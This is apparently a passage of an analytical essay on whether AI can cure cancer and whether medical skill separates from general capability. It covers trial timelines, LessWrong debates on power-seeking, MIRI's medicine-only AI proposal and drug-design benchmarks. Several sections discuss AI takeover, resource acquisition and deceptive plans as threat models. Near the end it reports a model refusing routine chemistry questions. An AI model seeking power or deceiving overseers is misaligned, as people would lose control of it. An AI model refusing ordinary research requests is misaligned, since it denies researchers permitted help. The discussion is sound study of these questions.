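By August 2026, according to Transformer, no drug that its makers described as AI-discovered had reached the market. Moderna used machine learning to develop a cancer vaccine that some people in the technology industry had presented as a product of AI. But the vaccine's phase I trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and laboratory work had started years earlier, so it is a better example of ordinary specialised software helping biologists.

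### Whether intelligence is what is scarce

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that a lack of intelligence isn't holding back new treatments. She cites an estimate that the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, but US drug approvals have stayed flat for decades. She also believes there are already more brilliant scientists than the available laboratories and money can support. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was about 20% when her father had it and 21.9% fourteen years later.

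The doubling of medical knowledge is a poor measure of intelligence. It probably reflects how much researchers publish more than anyone's ability to understand it, and a system that could read everything might become more useful as the literature grows. The spare scientists are better evidence for her view, because if adding good researchers without laboratories achieves little, adding a million artificial ones without them may achieve little too.

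Javorsky argues that AI does well where the rules are complete or the data are plentiful, and that biology has neither. A chess program is given every rule and the result of each game, but nobody has a list of the rules that a tumour follows. AlphaFold learned patterns from measured examples instead of simulating proteins atom by atom, which is possible without knowing the rules if there are enough examples. Javorsky's claim in the interview that simulating even a minute of a human body from the laws of physics would take more computer chips than could cover the earth is therefore the wrong test of what AI can do in biology.

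Cancer research lacks a comprehensive shared dataset. "There is no Cancer Data Bank," Transformer reports. Researchers have collected a great deal of information, but in incompatible formats, with important details missing, and often in old paper notebooks. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes an effort to build a shared dataset on cancer immunotherapy, treatment that uses the immune system, in a standard form that AI can learn from. In Britain, UK Biobank has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years and measured thousands of things in their bodies. Projects like these require money and patience more than exceptional intelligence.

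In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts much of this. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data and the complexity of living things as limits on what intelligence can do, and he says that developing a cancer cure may take some minimum time however clever the system is. But he expects powerful AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents better measurement methods. He thinks critics are wrong to imagine it as a tool for analysing existing data.

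Amodei thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, are responsible for more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as microscopes, gene sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes smarter researchers could make these discoveries at ten times the present rate, because the same few people often make several of them and because many could have been made years earlier. Scientists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

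I don't find either reason conclusive. People who make one great discovery tend to get more money, better equipment and keener students, which makes a second one more likely even if they are no cleverer than their colleagues. Scientists also spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what the system did in bacteria. A cleverer researcher might have seen the possibility much sooner, but would still have needed some of those results.

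In September 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, said that its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and CRISPR relies on one, so this is the kind of discovery that his argument needs. But a research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something important, but this example also can't show how far a model would get without years of researchers' laboratory work.

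Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, and that this could reduce cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more. In support, he notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. So even if AI compressed a century of the present trend into a decade, the reduction would fall short of his figure, and much of the present decline comes from less smoking and earlier detection. For his forecast to hold, AI would have to find better treatments than people would have found, as well as find them sooner.

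Still, the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both want better data, and both think today's AI is useful. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* treats faster experiments and better datasets as conditions for Amodei's forecast to come true. The two sides disagree about whether AI can bring about those conditions or has to wait for people to do so. AI has a fair chance of helping to produce data from cells, since a laboratory can run many cell experiments at once and a model can help choose them. It is less likely to help with data that come from people growing old and falling ill.

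Money is another scarce resource. Javorsky compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private investors will spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But most of those investors want a return from selling AI and would not otherwise have paid for cancer research.

### How quickly a trial can finish

Amodei argues in his essay that much of the slowness of trials comes from drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need thousands of patients to tell whether it is worth taking. Regulators approved the first mRNA COVID vaccines within nine months because they worked so well. If AI produces drugs with similarly obvious benefits, he expects testing to take about a year.

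Amodei is right that a trial of a more effective drug needs fewer patients. Suppose half of all patients with some cancer survive for a year. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that raises survival to 55%. If the drug raises it to 90%, the trial needs only about 17 in each group, which makes recruitment much quicker.

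Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, disputes Amodei's suggestion that better drugs would lead to one-year trials. Her main reason, according to Transformer, is that making a drug more likely to work doesn't make it faster to prove that it works, because learning whether patients stay free of cancer for five years takes five years. COVID was a much easier case, as Javorsky points out, because people fell ill within 7 to 10 days of exposure and scientists had already been working on mRNA technology for more than a decade.

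How much this matters depends on the cancer. When a disease kills most patients within months, an excellent drug would make an obvious difference within a year, and Amodei's estimate looks reasonable. With slow cancers, or treatments meant to stop a tumour from coming back, it would take years to show that even a perfect drug works. These include many of the cases where people would most like to use the word "cure".

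Speeding up the earlier stages has a limited effect while trials remain slow. The three trial phases take 10.8 years for an average cancer drug, according to one estimate reported in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. If the earlier stages take five years and AI makes them ten times faster, the total falls from 15.8 years to 11.3, a saving of less than a third. AI could also send many more drugs into trials at once, which would increase the number that become available but would not make any one drug available sooner.

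Testing those extra drugs would require more patients, and the 2019 analysis of phase III trials reports that nearly 60% of them failed to recruit as many people as they needed. Javorsky says that the number of patients can't be scaled up, but the same analysis reports that only 3% of US cancer patients took part in trials. The shortage is therefore mostly a problem of organisation, access and willingness, which people could reduce without any advance in AI.

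Trials would give results sooner if doctors could reliably predict how long a patient will live from an early sign, such as a substance in the blood. Amodei and Teslo both want better early signs. Some existing ones may be misleading. In the analysis by Yamamoto and colleagues, trials that measured how tumours responded had more than twice the odds of success of other trials, while trials that measured survival had about half the odds. One likely reason is that some drugs shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. AI could help find signs that predict survival more accurately, but checking them would require records of how long patients lived, and those come from trials that run at the present speed.

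## Whether medical skill can be separated from general capability

Someone can accept that minds have many abilities and still think that a less capable model cannot cure cancer. The abilities might be separable in principle but improve together in any system good enough to find a cure. Similarly, a person could conceivably write great novels without being able to read a newspaper, but nobody learns to write great novels without also learning to read.

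The correlations across language models' benchmark scores are consistent with this reply but don't prove it, because developers train those models to do many things at once. The reply depends on the causal claim that becoming good enough at medicine would itself make a system general. If so, a medicine-only AI would either remain too weak to cure cancer or become general. That would disappoint people who hope to get a cure without the highly capable AI they fear.

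### Searching for a plan that cures cancer

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022), a LessWrong post, gives one argument for this claim. The post is a partly fictional conversation with John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, about the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. The argument relies on "consequentialism", which here means choosing actions for their predicted effects (not the moral theory). A system can be consequentialist within a very small area. Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI, gives the example of a chess program that looks many moves ahead.

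Nearly all possible plans for curing cancer would fail. Wentworth's character says that most of those that might work involve acquiring resources and steering towards the goal, because this is a simple and effective way to achieve almost anything. But human values are complicated, so it takes much more information to describe a plan that respects them. If it takes 20 extra bits, and each bit halves the share of plans that fit the description, only about one in a million of the plans that work would also be acceptable to people.

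The argument applies even to an "oracle", an AI that answers questions but takes no actions, because the danger comes from the difficulty of finding a good plan, whoever carries it out. If someone asked an oracle for a plan to cure cancer, it would probably return one in which a powerful goal-pursuing system takes resources in harmful ways. People could inspect its plans and reject the harmful ones, but only if they recognised the harm, and they might have to read a great many plans before finding a good one.

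The counting is the weak point because developers don't draw plans at random from all possible ones. A model trained on the records of medical research will mostly suggest experiments like those that researchers already run. Raemon considers training an oracle to produce only reasonable-looking plans, and worries that some of these could be deceptive. This worry is fair, but it concerns whether people can spot a bad plan and doesn't depend on most plans being bad.

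In the comments, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave another reason to expect a goal-pursuing system. Nobody can write out a full research plan in advance, because the right next experiment depends on how the last one went. If each experiment has three possible results, a plan for twenty experiments in a row has about 3.5 billion branches. A surprising result may also force researchers to rethink the whole problem. The instruction "do some science and respond to the results" is much shorter, but whatever carries it out has to be able to do science. Soares was not sure that this applies to cancer, because he thought an enormous amount of fast trial and error could plausibly find a cure. Fast trial and error is possible with cells in a dish but not with patients, which may limit this approach.

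The forum post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a system that reaches distant targets despite unexpected obstacles will behave as though it wants to reach them. For example, a chess program that wins however its opponent moves behaves as though it wants checkmate, whatever is going on inside it. The post claims that it would be at least very surprising for a system to achieve long-term success without this goal-like behaviour.

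Curing cancer is a long task, but the AI doesn't have to supply the persistence. People can keep a drug programme going for ten years while software that predicts toxicity makes one prediction at a time. So the argument has force for an AI that would run the whole programme by itself, but much less for one that does some of the steps.

### The same argument applied to chess

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that the argument uses no facts about cancer. Its steps would be the same if one replaced "cure cancer" with beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture related to prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy.

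The conclusion is false for chess, since programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without trying to acquire resources. Ngo guessed that it is also false for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to suppose it is true for taking over the galaxy. The argument therefore proves too much unless its defenders can say where the line falls between safe and dangerous tasks, and why curing cancer is on the dangerous side.

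A possible objection is that people need drive and long-term planning to cure cancer. Ngo replied that evolution optimised people badly for many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why computers beat us so easily at chess. Chess programs have no ambitions, so a system with fewer ambitions than ours might also beat us at cancer research.

Another commenter, DaemonicSigil, suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and starting a large company are both hard, but only starting the company is entangled in this way. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold but thought some tasks were clearly past it, such as building a successful product in a crowded industry. A system that can outwit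 its competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general. Cancer is a mixed case by this standard, because the research is deeply entangled with the real world but understanding a tumour doesn't require outwitting anybody.

Garrett Baker offered a more usable test. He argued that chess programs are safe because their developers can describe the program's whole environment (the positions on a board) and define exactly what counts as winning. An AI for a harder problem could be safe if its developers could do the same, or if people could verify that its proposed actions would not be disastrous. He allowed that a specialised AI might solve cancer in this way. Some steps in drug discovery seem to pass his test, such as predicting protein shapes with AlphaFold, but running an entire drug programme does not, because it involves hospitals, regulators and investors.

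The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a powerful general AI might not approach chess the way a chess program does. A person who had to win would get a copy of Stockfish rather than study the game, and a powerful AI might acquire resources or get rid of its opponents. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that such a system would probably misbehave whatever task it had. He was asking how much the *first* AI able to do a given task would have to be like that. His chess example refutes the argument in its general form, but it doesn't show whether the first AI able to cure cancer would have to be like that, and Ngo did not claim to know.

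### Comparative advantage

Ngo did not expect an AI that does groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of 2022. He hoped that it would have a strong comparative advantage in science, meaning that, compared with people, it would be relatively better at science than at other activities. Such an AI might be far better than people at science but worse than them at gaining power.

He illustrated this with evolution. Humans took over the world without solving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is general but better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. A different kind of mind might solve the hypothesis first. Another commenter objected that people may have cared more about power than about the Riemann hypothesis. That weakens the analogy, since the order in which a species does things depends on its interests as well as its abilities.

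Ngo's idea is consistent with abilities that rise together, because they can still reach their thresholds at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's skill at gaining power is always half its skill at science, so the two correlate perfectly. If curing cancer requires 8 in science and taking over the world requires 6 in gaining power, the system can find the cure when its skill at gaining power is only 4, and it can't take over until its science reaches 12. So even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a system able to cure cancer could also seize power. Showing that would require the ratio and both thresholds, which nobody knows.

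Ngo accepted that this reasoning eventually stops helping, because a system with 12 in science could still be relatively better at science and yet be able to take over the world. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky thinks the reasoning fails even for the first systems that matter, because he regards intelligence as very strongly linked to agency (roughly, the drive and ability to pursue large goals over a long time). Ngo was less sure, because evolution selected people strongly for agency and the same need not be true of an AI.

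Companies train their leading models to carry out long tasks without supervision because customers want that. The first AI to cure cancer may therefore have plenty of agency, even if curing cancer doesn't require it.

### A model trained only on medical facts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, opposes building a medicine-only AI but has described in some detail how one might work. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) imagines a world where frontier AI research is banned everywhere except at one international centre, which has orders to stop at the first sign of danger. MIRI thinks even this centralised project would most likely end with everyone dead, and advises shutting the centre down. But it doesn't rule out success, so it sets out what it would try if forced to.

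A weak AI would first read medical papers and translate their facts into a special-purpose language. The centre would then train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about human psychology, reprogramming itself or the existence of a wider world. The translation matters because ordinary papers mention that world constantly, and an AI could learn a lot about their writers from the wording. MIRI thinks researchers could develop this AI further than a general one before they saw warning signs. It might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before it showed the first warning signs of the kind that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, showed routinely.

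MIRI says that an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get smarter in general, because some medical problems benefit from general intelligence. It describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world". For example, a gap every seventh day in a table of blood tests suggests that somebody takes Sundays off. A sufficiently intelligent system could infer more and more about that world, and could in time work out programming and machine learning for itself, as people did.

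Some subjects would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. MIRI's list includes computer programming, AI research, human psychology, the prediction of individual people, game theory and decision theory, and it notes that current models learn them all. In MIRI's view, every capability makes an AI less safe, some more than others. A medical AI would still need fairly general abilities to predict events and steer towards outcomes. The aim would be to give it a lot of medical skill while adding as little as possible of other capabilities.

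The project would also need people who would stop when something went wrong. MIRI says that AI companies try one fix after another until the visible problem goes away, which may only teach the system to hide it. It believes that very few people could run the project responsibly, and that governments would be unwise to take MIRI's word on who those people are. It doesn't expect the plan to work in practice and would "prefer not to try at all".

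Even people who believe that medicine and general intelligence eventually merge think the cure might come first. This is an educated guess, and they offer no experiment to support it. The note also doesn't discuss the practical difficulty of deciding which published results to believe when choosing a drug target. That depends partly on understanding researchers, who may exaggerate weak findings or leave failures unpublished. A model that knew only the extracted facts would lack some of the clues about which were true. The centre could add reliability ratings, but somebody who understood people would have to produce them.

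Much of the data on cancer is still missing, so the AI would also have to propose experiments and learn from the results. That is closer to pursuing a goal in the world than to answering questions about a fixed set of facts, although people could still decide which experiments to run.

### Specialists and generalists in drug design

If medical skill depends on general capability, the best general models should also be the best at designing drugs. Recent comparisons partly support this.

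*General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading general models with eleven chemistry models, most of them trained on large collections of molecular structures. For each of six properties, the models received 60 molecules with known values and predicted the values for 40 others. Ostarkov and colleagues repeated this with 15 different divisions of the same 100 molecules. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than predicting the average value for every molecule or, in the last row, guessing.

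| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemistry model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Energy of the lowest empty electron orbital | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Energy released or absorbed on entering water | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility in water | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Preference for fat over water | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Blocking the BACE1 protein | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Astra clearly won on the first five tasks. It lost to the chemistry model in all 15 repeats on BACE1, an enzyme that drug companies have tried to block in Alzheimer's disease. This was the only task about a drug's effect on its target. Ostarkov and colleagues suggest that the chemistry models did better there because their training data were mostly molecules relevant to biochemistry. But a result on one protein isn't enough to show that specialist models are generally better at this kind of task.

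The chemistry models were also a weaker comparison than their name suggests. A modern program for analysing tables, given simple lists of molecular features devised by chemists, scored 0.64 for solubility and 0.86 for the energy of entering water. It beat the best chemistry model on both, but not Astra.

The molecules came from public datasets, so a general model might have seen the answers in training. To check, Ostarkov and colleagues scrambled the 60 known values given as examples, which should have made the examples useless, but the general models still did surprisingly well. The researchers suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 had memorised some answers. But the test can't show whether a model remembered the answers or worked them out, because a good chemist given nonsensical examples would ignore them and reason from the structures.

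More data narrowed the gap. With 1,000 known values of the orbital energy, the best chemistry model scored 0.91 and Astra scored 0.93. With 10,000, the best chemistry model reached 0.97, though nobody tested Astra with that many. Broad training therefore seems most useful where measurements are scarce, as they often are in new research.

This is evidence that chemical skill can't be separated from broad knowledge at present skill levels. It is weaker evidence that chemical skill can't be separated from general capability, because Astra had to answer directly, without running code, and the task didn't require long-term planning or an understanding of people. Ostarkov and colleagues think Astra won because it had learned about molecules' properties and the laws that govern them, while the chemistry models had mostly learned which molecules exist. They compare this to training a language model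 on a list of words with no sentences. A specialist trained on scientific facts of every kind, like the one MIRI imagines, might do as well as Astra, but no such model was among the eleven.

General models may lose their advantage when little has been written about a problem. *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design* (2025) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a small model trained on molecules. The general models usually proposed better candidates, probably because their training data included writing about the target proteins. But the small model did better on DBH, a less studied protein. The models are old now, and the small model needed an extra processing step that may have worsened its results on the other proteins. If the pattern holds, it matters for cancer, since a new treatment may well depend on a protein that little has been written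 about.

Further training can also turn a weaker general model into a specialist. In *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design*, Chennakesavalu, Shmilovich and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on chemistry problems to train an openly available 30-billion-parameter model. The resulting model, Aspen, was competitive with leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic at improving a molecule over several rounds, although it had started well behind them. A model can therefore compete with the leaders at one part of drug design without matching them overall.

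Aspen improved most on problems that a computer could mark, such as designing a molecule with a given weight or structure. Both Aspen and the leading models struggled to predict laboratory measurements, such as how strongly a molecule acts on its target. Chennakesavalu and colleagues think that the extra training mainly sharpens knowledge a model already has, and that Aspen probably lacked the knowledge these predictions need. Aspen also began as a general model, so it can't show whether a model trained only on chemistry could gain the same skill.

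General models still need specialised software. *SMDD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of drug design problems, tested seven models, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 40.2%. Each model could make limited use of two specialised programs, one that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein and another that predicts properties such as toxicity. Even so, the models did badly on problems that required reasoning about three-dimensional shape. Newer models may score higher, but these results are for general models combined with specialised software, and the problems cover only a small part of the work of finding a treatment.

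### Models trained without medicine

Researchers have also tested whether a skill can be separated from general capability by removing its subject from the training data and measuring what else gets worse. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They built a classifier to flag medical words and phrases in a large collection of educational web pages, then trained language models that either learned nothing from the flagged text or saw a blank marker in its place.

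The largest filtered models scored about at chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One told users that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not noticeably change. The most heavily filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

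At this scale, a model can lose nearly all of its medical knowledge while keeping its other abilities, and its general ability did not make up for the loss. This counts against the idea that a model with enough general ability will also be good at medicine. The small loss in biology suggests that closely related subjects are harder to separate than distant ones.

But a medicine-only AI would require the opposite separation, with medicine present and most other subjects missing. Medical skill may depend on those subjects, as the top floor of a house depends on the floors below, and Rathi and Radford did not test whether it does. A direct test would be to train increasingly large models on medical facts alone and check whether their skill at programming or at predicting people's behavior rose along with their skill at medicine.

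The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, and answering exam questions is far easier than finding a new treatment. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a forbidden subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples in a user's question. If so, the clean separation they found would disappear as models approached the capability needed to find a cure.

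Somewhat larger models already show signs of this problem. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing documents related to biological weapons from training data while trying to leave general knowledge intact. Rathi and Radford report that this kind of filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. Knowledge may therefore be easier to remove than the ability to use it. A general model without medical training might do some useful medical work with a good library, but it would still lack whatever researchers learn from long practice.

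### Risks from a narrow medical model

A model that could cure cancer but not take over the world could still do serious harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that loss of control may require general intelligence, but many other serious risks do not. A malicious expert trying to develop a new biological weapon would need only a model that is strong in biology. Transformer expects that if AI progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

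Medicine is close to such an area. A program that predicts toxicity helps chemists avoid poisonous molecules, but it could also help someone find them. A model that can work out how a virus enters human cells might help someone design a treatment or a more infectious virus. The subjects MIRI wants to keep out of a medical AI, such as programming and psychology, are mainly ones that would help the AI act against people, so leaving them out would do little to stop people from misusing it.

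Developers could try to filter out the most dangerous biology as well. But biology scores fell a little when Rathi and Radford removed medicine, and removing knowledge about weapons could similarly damage the medical skills closest to it. The damage would probably be greater for infectious diseases than for most cancers, because infectious diseases likely overlap more with weapons knowledge.

Restrictions on what a model will answer, like the temporary one on Fable 5, can also hinder legitimate research. In the tests by Ostarkov and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused some requests to predict how soluble a compound is, whether it dissolves better in fat than in water, and whether it blocks BACE1, all ordinary questions in drug research. A developer can prevent some misuse by limiting access to trusted laboratories instead, but then has to decide which laboratories to trust.
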